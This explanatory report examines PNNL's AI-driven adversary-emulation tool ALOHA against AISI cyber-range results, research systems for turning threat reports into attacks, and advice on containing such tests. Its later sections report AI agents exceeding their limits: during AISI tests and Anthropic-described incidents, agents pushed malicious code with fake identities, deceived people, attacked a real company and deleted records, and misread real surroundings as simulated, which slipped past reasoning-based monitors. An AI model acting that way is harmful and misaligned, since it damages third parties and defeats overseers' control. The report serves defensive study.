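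AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the planned route has 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the original evaluation gave the model a standard scaffold with security tools. A second range, Cooling Tower, is the closer match for PNNL's plant because it is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

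AISI first compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A budget ten times as large improved results by up to 59%, but no run got past step 22. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps out of seven, and none completed more than three.

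In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, but in the parts that consist of ordinary office computing, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that a newer version of the model completed both ranges. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which completed the company network in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released models had already done so (CAISI, 2026).

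The table gives the results for runs with up to 100 million tokens. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Model | When published | Company network: average steps (of 32) | Company network: complete attacks | Industrial range: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
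| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | – |

These results don't include Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in the plant test. AISI's April list of tested models includes Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, the versions immediately before and after it. Sonnet 4 would presumably have scored between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, which would have left it far from completing the company network.

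AISI also estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would have grown about twelvefold between July 2025 and December 2026. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it is based on short, separate tasks and few models, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend.

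These early ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no defenders or defensive software and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports results for a network with stronger security and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

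*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as that of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and research. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems and received no advice on how to do it. They tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

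The network still had gaps that a well-run company might have closed. Its protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Its cyber tests normally allow internet access as well. In one evaluation, agents used that access for malicious activity on the software site GitHub, which AISI disclosed in July 2026.

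Industrial equipment is no longer the obstacle for AI models that the early Cooling Tower results suggested. In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen tested models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, a model went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Models also moved physical equipment, a type of result PNNL has not reported for its plant.

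### Finding a route and following one

ALOHA's results appear at first to contradict those from AISI's ranges. In February 2026, the best model in AISI's comparison completed at most 22 of 32 steps, but ALOHA had completed more than 100 steps in summer 2025 with an older, weaker model.

Part of the explanation is that steps differ in size. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, an average of more than 37 minutes a step. At five minutes each, PNNL's 100 steps would take a person less than half as long in total. Steps can also vary in length within one attack. In the February comparison, AISI estimated that the whole route would take an expert 14 hours, and that the 22 steps completed in the best run would take about six. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. The number of steps in the plant test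 is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack was.

The more important difference is that ALOHA starts with a description of the attack. An agent on one of AISI's ranges has to discover which machines exist, which are vulnerable and how one weakness leads to another, and it may spend hours on ideas that fail. ALOHA gets much of this information from the threat report. In the wholesaler's case, Claude would know from the start that the gang found a password in a shared folder and used it to reach the file server. It would still have to find the right folder and write working commands, but it wouldn't have to devise the plan. PNNL's ready-made tools reduced the work further. A model that can follow a description of a 100-step attack could easily fail to work out a 32-step attack on its own.

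The two kinds of test also reward different behaviour. On AISI's ranges, an agent gets credit for progress towards the objective, and using a shortcut that the designers overlooked, such as the one created by the router mistake in the December test, can be a sign of skill. In an emulation, the same shortcut would spoil the result because it would leave the original attacker's methods untested. Alarms did not affect a model's score on The Last Ones, but they are among the main things defenders run emulations to observe.

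A high score on a range is therefore weak evidence that a model would re-enact an attack faithfully. It is better evidence of how well a model would handle the problem-solving in ALOHA's job, such as filling the gaps in a vague report or finding another way when a tool fails. The models of late 2026 should do these things much better than Sonnet 4 did, and might need fewer ready-made tools. Truong told SIGNAL Media that the team follows new models closely and equips ALOHA to use them. PNNL has not published a repeat of the plant test with any of these newer models.

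## Does the rebuilt attack match the real one?

An agent that improvises can reach the original attacker's goal without following the same steps, so matching the goal and matching the steps are separate tests. When Claude worked around a failed tool in the water treatment plant test, the run continued, but the team did not learn how the plant's defences would have handled the planned method.

PNNL (2026) illustrates four stages of using ALOHA, none of which involves comparing the rebuilt attack with the report. The laboratory has published no fidelity figures, and the advantages SIGNAL Media describes are savings of time and money. But researchers elsewhere have measured the fidelity of similar systems, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

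### When the route matters

The main argument for letting an agent improvise is that real attackers do. If the wholesaler had removed the password from its shared folder, the gang would probably have looked somewhere else. An emulation that stopped when it found no password there would make the firm look safer than it is.

But Claude may not improvise as the gang would. The gang would use tools it already had and tricks that had worked on earlier victims, while Claude uses whatever its training and ready-made tools suggest. Suppose the gang would next have phoned the clerk and posed as technical support, but Claude tries to guess passwords instead. The firm would learn how it fares against Claude, which is useful, but it would not have tested itself against the gang.

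Reaching the goal is the right test for a firm that wants to know whether an intruder with the gang's aims could get its customer records. The route matters more if the firm wants to know whether a known attack would trigger an alarm, whether a repair has closed a particular gap, or which of two security products detects more. The firm could answer both kinds of question with one run if ALOHA recorded the failure of the original step before trying something else.

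### How much of an attack is on record

Matching the attacker's route also requires a record of it. In *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025) examined how much of such a record MITRE's public data provides. MITRE distributes its catalogue in STIX, a machine-readable format for sharing threat information, and includes records of individual attack campaigns. These records list the techniques investigators observed but generally leave out the order of the steps, the settings, the access rights each step needs and the conditions on the victim's network. Only 43% of the catalogue's techniques appear in any campaign record.

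Software might fill these gaps if most attacks followed a common pattern, so the researchers looked for one. They arranged each campaign's techniques by tactic and measured the longest ordered sequence that pairs of campaigns shared. These sequences were short, about as long as those shared by randomised campaigns. Several quite different attacks can therefore fit the same record, and the data don't show which one took place.

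Ferraz and colleagues also ran eight prepared attacks in Caldera. All eight finished, with 109 successful steps in total, but only because analysts had supplied the missing details. To address this, the researchers propose labeling what in each step came from the record and what an analyst or a language model added. ALOHA would benefit from the same labels, even though it starts from ordinary prose, which usually contains more about the order of events than a STIX record does.

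### The closest measured system

The best available comparison with ALOHA is a South Korean system that also turns threat reports into Caldera runs and repairs the steps that fail. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 11 reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency published between 2020 and 2024. The reports describe real intrusions, including ransomware attacks, spying on individuals and an attack through a company's central management software.

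The system's language model reads a report a few pages at a time and lists what the attacker was trying to achieve. It then uses this list and a security operator's description of the test network to write commands and work out which steps depend on others. Other software converts the commands into Caldera abilities and runs them. If a step fails, the system sorts the error into one of four types: a badly written command, a missing permission or prerequisite, a missing file or machine, or a timeout. The model then uses the error, its type and the history of earlier repairs to rewrite the command. The system allows up to three rounds of repair.

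The test network had three Windows machines: one that outsiders could reach, one internal computer and one server that managed the company's accounts. The researchers cut the network off from the internet and switched off Windows Defender and other security software, to measure the quality of the attacks rather than the defences. They tried four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast) and ran each one five times on each report, for a total of 220 runs.

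Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to the model in PNNL's plant test, did best overall. Its attacks averaged 27.3 steps, of which 69.6% ran successfully at first and 84.2% after repair. The attacks built from all 11 reports passed the first test by reaching their final goals, which were to steal data, encrypt it, or both.

For the second test, Choi and colleagues compared the techniques in each rebuilt attack with those in the report. Precision, the share of the rebuilt attack's techniques that also appear in the report, averaged 74%, so about a quarter of the techniques were added by the model. Recall, the share of the report's techniques that also appear in the rebuilt attack, averaged 52%, so the model left out almost half of the techniques in the report.

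Precision and recall can be far apart, as they were for the second report, which describes a phishing campaign. In the case the researchers examined closely, 19 techniques appeared in both the report and the rebuilt attack, 2 only in the rebuilt attack and 35 only in the report. Precision was 90%, because 19 of the 21 techniques in the rebuilt attack were in the report, but recall was only 35%, because the report had 54 techniques in total.

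One of the 35 missing techniques was searching for passwords in files, which is the technique the furniture wholesaler needs to test. A firm like this could have run the emulation, watched it reach its goal and never discovered the password in its shared folder. Some of the other omissions matter less because the model had combined those techniques with neighbouring steps. For example, it gathered and compressed stolen data in one action where the report listed two. Recall therefore somewhat understates what the rebuilt attack did.

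The results for individual reports confirm that success and fidelity are different things. The table gives averages over five runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Subject of the report | Steps that ran, after repair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign (second report) | 96% | 95% | 42% |
| Intrusion with several kinds of malware | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| Ransomware tailored to each victim | 86% | 60% | 37% |
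| Intrusion through an unknown software flaw | 92% | 54% | 53% |
| Attack through central management software | 69% | 54% | 60% |
| Average of all 11 reports | 84% | 74% | 52% |

Of the 11 reports, the phishing campaign had the highest success rate but one of the lower recalls. The attack through management software had the lowest success rate but above-average recall. The correlation between step success and recall across all the reports is about −0.14, close to zero. A high execution success rate for ALOHA, if PNNL published one, would therefore be very weak evidence of how closely its rebuilt attacks match the real ones.

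A model can improve its success rate by attempting fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate after repair, at 87.9%, but its attacks averaged only 13.3 steps, and its combined score for precision and recall was the lowest of the four models.

### What the Korean figures leave out

Even these fidelity figures probably overstate the match. They compare lists of techniques, so a rebuilt attack could score 100% with the wrong procedure for every technique or with the steps in an unrealistic order. The model also chose the technique label for each step it wrote, and a label may not match what the command does. Precision and recall count the techniques in the planned attack, whether or not the steps ran. If failures were spread evenly, about 44% of the techniques in a typical report would have been both included and carried out (84% of 52%).

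The success figures have a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues allowed the model to write a simulated substitute where a real command was impossible, and one of their example repairs replaces a failed attempt to gather information with fallback output. These steps run without error but do not do what the attacker did, and the researchers do not report how many there were. They counted an attack as reaching its goal if the step for that goal existed and ran, which is a weaker standard than checking that an intruder could have reached the goal from the first step.

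This standard also explains how every attack could succeed when 16% of the steps failed. If all 27 steps were necessary and each worked 84% of the time, only about one run in 100 would succeed. But Caldera continued after steps failed, and many of the failed steps cannot have been necessary for the last step to work.

Repairs can make the rebuilt attack less like the real one. Some only corrected punctuation, but others replaced the attacker's tool with one built into Windows, moved files to a different folder or ran a command with higher privileges. Any of these other repairs can change what a defender's monitoring software records. A system that corrects every command would also remove mistakes that identify an attacker, such as those in the Conti playbook.

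The speed and cost results are more encouraging. Writing and repairing an attack took 3.3 minutes per report on average and cost $0.35 in model fees. Setting up and running it brought the total to about 23 minutes, or 51 seconds a step. At that pace a 100-step attack would take about 85 minutes, which makes PNNL's three hours for the water treatment plant believable. As at PNNL, however, people had prepared the network in advance, and some reports needed extra setup, such as a website for the attacker to break into.

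The comparison with manual work is weaker because it doesn't measure how long an expert worked on each scenario. Choi and colleagues compare their 3.3 minutes with the average of 5.1 months between new scenarios in a public library of hand-made emulations, which gained 14 scenarios in about six years.

### Choosing tested actions instead of writing new ones

An earlier system, AURORA, avoids some of these problems by not letting a language model write the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues built it from 5,555 actions that existing security tools can perform (*From Sands to Mansions*, 2024). A language model reads the tools' documentation and records what must be true before each action and what is true afterwards. A conventional planning program then links the actions so that, for instance, a step requiring an administrator's password can only come after one that obtains it. Where several chains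 are possible, the program gives priority to actions that resemble the techniques in the threat report.

This method measures whether the steps of an attack belong together, a part of fidelity that precision and recall don't cover. A real attacker stealing data sends out the files collected in an earlier step. Many automated tests collect one file and send out another, so they include the listed techniques but look quite different to a defender. Compressing files, for example, is normally innocent and becomes suspicious only between collecting data and sending it out. Wang and colleagues measured the share of steps that involved a file, process or similar item from another step in the same attack. It was 99.4% for AURORA, 93.4% for MITRE's hand-made emulations and 54.6% for Caldera's ready-made profiles.

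AURORA still departs from the report when it has to. In an emulation of the Phobos ransomware, it lacked a malicious program that the report named, so it used a similar one and rearranged the later steps to fit. The attack kept its logic, but it would not have triggered a detection rule for the named program.

Wang and colleagues also ran a check that the Korean study did not. For each of 50 reports, they built one attack with guidance from the report and another without it. The guided attacks contained 17.0 of the report's techniques on average, and the unguided ones contained 13.0. The unguided attacks still had about three quarters as many matches because many techniques are common to most attacks. Some of the 74% precision in the Korean results may have the same explanation. To show that ALOHA follows a report, PNNL would have to show that the attacks it builds from that report match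 it better than they match other reports.

Choi and colleagues compared their system with AURORA on ten reports from AURORA's own collection, again using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table's last row is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of shared techniques, divided by the number in the report plus the number in the rebuilt attack. In the phishing example, it would be 38 out of 75, or 51%.

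| Average over ten reports | AURORA | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran at first | 60.7% | 32.9% |
| Steps that ran after repair | – | 65.2% |
| Precision | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| Recall | 23.9% | 34.7% |
| F1 score | 26.1% | 30.6% |

The Korean system did slightly better than AURORA. It had the better F1 score on six of the ten reports and, after repair, the better success rate on five, with one tie. The comparison may be unfair to AURORA. Choi and colleagues write that AURORA moves on when a command fails, but Wang and colleagues describe it as discarding the failed action and replanning that stage of the attack. The Korean team tested finished attack scripts that AURORA's developers had published, and these presumably cannot replan.

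The first row of percentages shows the advantage of using tested actions. AURORA's steps worked at first almost twice as often as the Korean system's, which caught up only after its repairs. If ALOHA's ready-made tools work reliably, they should give it some of the same advantage, but they would also steer attacks towards whatever PNNL has built tools for.

The large drop in fidelity from one set of reports to the other is more worrying for ALOHA. The Korean system's F1 score was 60.5% on the Korean reports and about half that on AURORA's. The Korean reports averaged 30,840 words, were organised by ATT&CK technique and included log entries and commands, while AURORA's averaged 5,561 words. The test networks also differed, and one of the ten reports named only five techniques, which makes high precision almost impossible. Still, a rebuilt attack can hardly be more faithful than its source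 allows, and defenders facing a new threat are more likely to have a short report than a 40-page one.

### Varying the route on purpose

The user gives Bounty Hunter a goal, and it works out its own steps rather than following those in a threat report. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) designed it as an addition to Caldera that chooses among more than 1,700 actions without using a language model.

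Bounty Hunter gives each action a value equal to the action's own reward plus a fraction of the value of the best action it makes possible. With the standard settings, the goal has a reward of 1,000, every other action has a reward of 1, and the fraction is 0.4. The action just before the goal then has a value of 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and the one before that has a value of 1 + 0.4 × 401, or about 161. Bounty Hunter always chooses the available action with the highest value, which leads it towards the goal. If an action fails, it tries the next best.

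In the main experiment, Bounty Hunter had to take control of a small Windows network, given only a range of addresses to search. The researchers had added 22 actions from an emulation of APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. Bounty Hunter looked for a password in local files, found none, obtained one by another method and reached the goal in about 12.5 minutes. PNNL uses Claude for this kind of recovery, but it does not require a language model if people have already written suitable alternatives.

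The result was a success by the first test only. The researchers replaced APT29's phishing email with password guessing as the way in, and they did not measure how closely the rest of the attack resembled the original campaign. Bounty Hunter can be restricted to a chosen group's techniques, but this doesn't ensure that it does everything the group did.

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues say training should use different routes to the same goal, because staff who have practised against an attack will recognise an exact repeat. A fair comparison of two security products, they add, needs the same attack each time. Bounty Hunter supports both uses. With random choice switched on, it produced 999 different sequences in 1,000 runs, ranging from 4 to 57 actions. Giving the goal ten times the reward made it pursue the goal more directly, with 628 different sequences and an average of about 5 actions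 instead of 16. A user who needs an exact repeat can fix the starting point of the random choices.

### Does an emulated gang still look like itself?

*Synthetic APTs* directly tests the argument about improvisation. If an agent adapts as a particular group would, agents playing different groups should behave differently. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 profiles, drawn from ATT&CK's group pages, of five groups: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 and APT44, the Chinese group APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The agent played each group four times, for 20 runs in all, on two test networks that another AI agent was defending.

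All ten attacks on the first network, a model of a technology company, compromised at least two machines. On that network, between 55% (Lazarus) and 80% (APT29) of the techniques the agent used were ones that ATT&CK associates with the group it was playing, which is fairly high precision in the Korean study's terms. Across all the runs, the agent used between 4% and 34% of the group's techniques that were possible on the test network, so recall was poor.

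The agent began the same way for every group, by scanning the network, checking which services were running and guessing passwords. The attacks differed only later, in how the agent stole credentials and moved between machines. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent took over the defenders' software for managing computers and used it to send commands, a tactic that appears in none of the five profiles. The agent did not use custom malware or try to remove forensic evidence in any run, although such habits help investigators tell real groups apart.

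The researchers conclude that anyone with a capable model can now pass for a known group, which threatens the practice of identifying attackers by their techniques. They also write that the agents' traces bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles. High precision with low recall can support both statements, since most of what the agent did matched the group's behavior but it left out most of what the group does. The precision would be more convincing if a comparison showed that the agent playing APT28 matched APT28 much better than it matched Lazarus, because many of the matching techniques are common to all five groups.

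The agents' shared habits are the more useful finding for defenders. When these agents had to improvise, they mostly acted like Claude rather than like the group they were playing, so a team that practised against all five groups would partly have faced the same opponent each time. The study used one attacking model and one main scaffold, although a smaller test on a second scaffold reproduced the results for APT28 and APT29. ALOHA should keep closer to the original because it receives an account of a particular attack, whereas these agents had only a general profile. When the account lacks a detail or a step fails, ALOHA still has to overcome the same tendency to improvise like Claude rather than like the original attacker.

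### What a blocked attack proves

Suppose the wholesaler changes its defences, reruns the gang's attack and sees the login to the file server blocked. The firm then knows that its defences stopped this version of the attack on these machines with these settings, but the next version might still succeed.

Small changes to an attack can greatly affect whether it is detected. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues collected the same information about a Windows network in two ways, once with a well-known hacking script and once with programs already present in Windows. Based on the log entries and alerts each method produced, they rated the script 2 for detectability and the Windows programs 1.27. A detection rule written for the script could easily miss the other method. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in three research intrusion detection systems. All three did markedly worse on AURORA's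 attacks than on the older collections researchers normally use, and the best detected 48%.

A firm can make this problem worse by replaying the same unchanged attack until it likes the result, and the replays Axios describes would make that easy. Its defences may end up fitting the incidental details of that attack and work less well against others.

The wholesaler also has to check what its defences blocked. Ordinary antivirus software detects and stops the standard Caldera client, so Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues had to turn theirs off. If the wholesaler left its antivirus on, the test could end before the gang's first step and show only that the antivirus detects Caldera. The firm could make an exception for the client, but the antivirus might then also miss things it would have caught in a real attack.

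If an early step of the attack is blocked, the later steps go untested. On the second network in *Synthetic APTs*, internal barriers kept almost every attack near its starting point, so the runs showed little about how the defenders would handle an intruder who got further. A firm in that position could give the emulation the access it failed to get and continue from the next step.

Testing more variants helps, but slowly. If the wholesaler ran 30 variants and stopped them all, up to about 10% of possible variants could still get through, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.9^30 is about 4%). This assumes the 30 were a random sample of what attackers would try, which is unlikely if they all came from a single language model.

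The type of defence therefore matters as well as the number of tests. In *Synthetic APTs*, the most effective measure in all 20 runs was changing the security tools' default passwords, which removed an opportunity for every attacker, whatever its method. Removing the administrator's password from the wholesaler's shared folder also defeats every method of searching that folder, while a rule that recognises one search command doesn't stop the others.

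## Keeping the simulated attack contained

Every replay or variant of an emulated attack carries out real actions. If ALOHA encrypts a folder on the wholesaler's file server, nobody can read those files until someone restores them. IT Brew lists destroying assets among ALOHA's actions, and when a step fails, Claude may choose a command that nobody planned. Defenders therefore have to control where the attack runs and what it can reach.

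Containment matters most in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, where even a routine check can do damage. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three accidents. Two began when someone checked which devices on a network would answer. In one, a nine-foot robot arm on standby swung 180 degrees. In the other, a chip-making system froze, ruining $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third accident, consultants testing a gas company's office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

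All three accidents happened about 20 or more years ago, and some newer controllers handle unexpected traffic better. But plants keep equipment for a long time, and reconnaissance consists largely of checks like these. An emulated attack could therefore stop a machine during reconnaissance, before any step that looks dangerous.

### PNNL's offline environment

According to PNNL, the attack runs on "the original target system", which sits in a "siloed, offline environment". This is probably a copy, since few organisations could shut down their working machines for each round of attack and repair, but PNNL could also mean that defenders disconnect the real system. In the water treatment test, the target was CELR's scale model, so no drinking water was at risk.

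PNNL doesn't explain how ALOHA reaches Claude from an offline environment. Anthropic hosts Claude, and IT Brew reports that ALOHA connects to both the model and the test machine. PNNL could prepare an attack online and carry the finished commands into a closed network. In the plant test, however, Claude saw a tool fail and chose another, so during that run, at least, it must have received results and sent back new instructions.

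ALOHA could plausibly run on a machine with two connections, one to Claude and one to the test network. "Offline" would then describe only the test machines. This setup can be safe if the machine running ALOHA can only exchange text with Claude and send commands to the test network. If it can also reach the wider internet or the laboratory's own network, an agent that runs commands on it may be able to reach them too.

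The connection also carries information out. If ALOHA found the administrator's password in a copy of the wholesaler's shared folder, the password would probably go to Claude with the rest of the output. This matters little for an invented company at CELR, but a faithful copy of a real network may contain real secrets. Stouffer and colleagues recommend weighing the risks and benefits before connecting OT to any other system, and documenting the decision. An organisation that cannot allow any outside connection would need to run a model on its own hardware, and PNNL has not announced a version of ALOHA that allows this.

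### A copy, a cyber range or the live network

The wholesaler would learn most from an attack on its live network, which has the real settings and the staff who would have to respond to a real attack. But a mistake could encrypt real orders, and the attack might spread to other companies. CISA describes a red team that found unsecured administrator credentials, moved freely through an organisation's Windows network and then crossed into an external partner's systems.

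ALOHA can delete backups and encrypt files on a copy of the firm's systems without harming the business. But the results are only useful to the extent that the copy matches the real systems. If the copy's monitoring software has its factory settings and fails to detect a login, that reveals little about the real file server. The firm also has to keep the copy up to date and replace its secrets. For example, the shared folder should still contain an administrator's password, but one that works only in the copy.

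A cyber range avoids the expense of building a copy, and one with physical equipment, such as CELR, can show what an attack does to pumps and tanks. A range is a good place to train staff or test whether an emulation works. But it is someone else's network, so an attack there would not reveal the password in the wholesaler's shared folder.

For OT, Stouffer and colleagues recommend a risk analysis to choose between the live system, an offline replica and a laboratory system. They suggest using a replicated or simulated system for penetration tests. If testers must use the working equipment, they may need to take it offline first, preferably during a planned outage. Tests on an office network also need extra care so that they don't spread to the plant, as one did at the gas company.

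The 2023 guide also advises care with automated testing tools. NIST has begun revising the guide, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI and on digital twins, which are software models of physical systems.

A firm could also combine these options. The wholesaler could run the whole attack on a copy, then repeat only the weekend login on the live network, using a saved command while someone watches. This would test the real monitoring software without letting Claude improvise on the real file server.

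### Permission, stopping and restoring

Whichever environment a defender chooses, NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends a written plan signed by everyone responsible. The plan lists which systems testers may and may not touch, which kinds of test are allowed, and who may carry them out. It also covers how to handle sensitive data and what to do if something goes wrong. If the wholesaler rents space on another company's network, that company will usually have to agree in writing too.

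NIST wrote this guidance in 2008 for human testers, who can read a list of forbidden systems and understand why it matters. Claude can also read the list, but an emulation that changes its own steps needs limits that work even if Claude doesn't follow instructions. For example, the wholesaler should block the test machines from reaching the payroll system, as well as instructing ALOHA not to access it.

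The incident response plan should include a way to stop the attack quickly. At the pace of the plant test, ALOHA could do a lot while people looked for someone with the authority to end the run. Stopping Caldera's server would prevent new instructions from reaching the test machines, but a command that had already started could continue, so the person in charge also needs a way to pause or disconnect the machines.

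In a plant, stopping the commands may not be enough, because a pump could still be running or a valve could still be open. Someone has to know how to return the equipment to a safe state. OT staff and operators are the most likely to know how, and Stouffer and colleagues recommend including OT staff and an operator in the assessment team.

After a simulated attack, the testers have to remove what it left behind. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a red team broke into an infrastructure organisation through a web shell (a program for controlling a web server remotely) that another company had left there after an earlier security assessment. NIST tells testers to remove their tools and any files those tools created, and to disable or delete the accounts made for the test.

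A clean-up based on the original plan could miss something, because Claude may have used a different tool during the ALOHA run. Restoring every test machine from an image saved before the run is safer and gives the next run the same starting point. In a plant, the testers also have to restore the controllers' programs and settings, the valve positions and the water levels.

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

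An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what can happen when a test relies mainly on instructions to contain an agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. They switched off the developers' filters against misuse and provided internet access so the agents could download tools. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

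In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval for it. A project maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to deceive other real people, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

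Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

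AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they had not broken out of their test environment.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going outside the test. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had an open internet connection and no misuse filters. The criticism is fair, and AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Still, the set-up cannot be the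 whole explanation, because agents stayed within bounds in most runs.

In response, AISI said it was adding finer controls over what agents on its ranges can reach and requiring staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It was also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It now advises testers to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits.

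### Tests that should have been offline

A properly closed network would have prevented the actions AISI found, but testers can be wrong about whether a network is closed. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One outside company had built all the tests. CyberScoop reports that the labs involved belonged to Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks.

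In one incident, Claude attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted records. Emulations carry a related risk because threat reports often contain the names of real victims and the addresses of servers the attackers used. If a supposedly closed test network had an outside connection, ALOHA could contact a real victim or server by following the report. Defenders can reduce this risk by replacing real names and addresses with invented ones that exist only inside the test network, and by checking before each run that the test machines cannot reach anything outside it.

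Telling the model that it is in a simulation does not make the test safer. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic first regarded the four incidents mainly as operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of the incidents.

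Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. Those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed it because that reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. AISI's alert, by contrast, came from data leaving its systems. A defender using ALOHA should therefore monitor the network's outgoing traffic rather than rely on Claude's explanation of what it is doing.

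Irregular still argues that evaluators need internet access to test models' abilities fully, according to CyberScoop, but Semafor reported that the company had cut off access until it had a new way to contain the models. ALOHA needs the internet less because the threat report supplies the plan and PNNL prepares tools in advance. If the original attacker downloaded a program from an outside server or sent stolen files to one, another machine on the test network can stand in for it. The South Korean team's test network had no internet connection either.

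### When the defence works

Nobody has publicly reported an incident like these involving ALOHA. ALOHA works in a closed environment and follows an attack that has been described to it, while AISI's agents had internet access and had to find their own attack route. The model in PNNL's published test, Claude Sonnet 4, was also much older than Mythos 5, although PNNL intends to use newer models as they are released.

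The similarity is in what happens after a step fails. Truong told SIGNAL Media that ALOHA had gone outside the team's plan to reach its objective. A strong defence gives it more reason to leave the plan. Each time the wholesaler closes a route and runs the attack again, Claude has fewer ways to reach the customer records, and eventually it may have none within the limits of the test. AISI suspects that tasks like this push models towards breaking rules.

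ALOHA therefore needs to be able to treat a blocked attack as a finished test. In one incident Anthropic describes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. PNNL could limit retries and let Claude report that a defence has stopped the attack. PNNL has not said when ALOHA stops retrying a failed step.

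## What a small IT team would gain and still need

The PNNL researchers expect small organisations to benefit most from ALOHA, although large security departments can find staff to supervise an emulation. Truong told IT Brew that any team could find it useful, "but particularly small". Willis said that it makes the work easy enough that "a single IT person could do adversary emulation".

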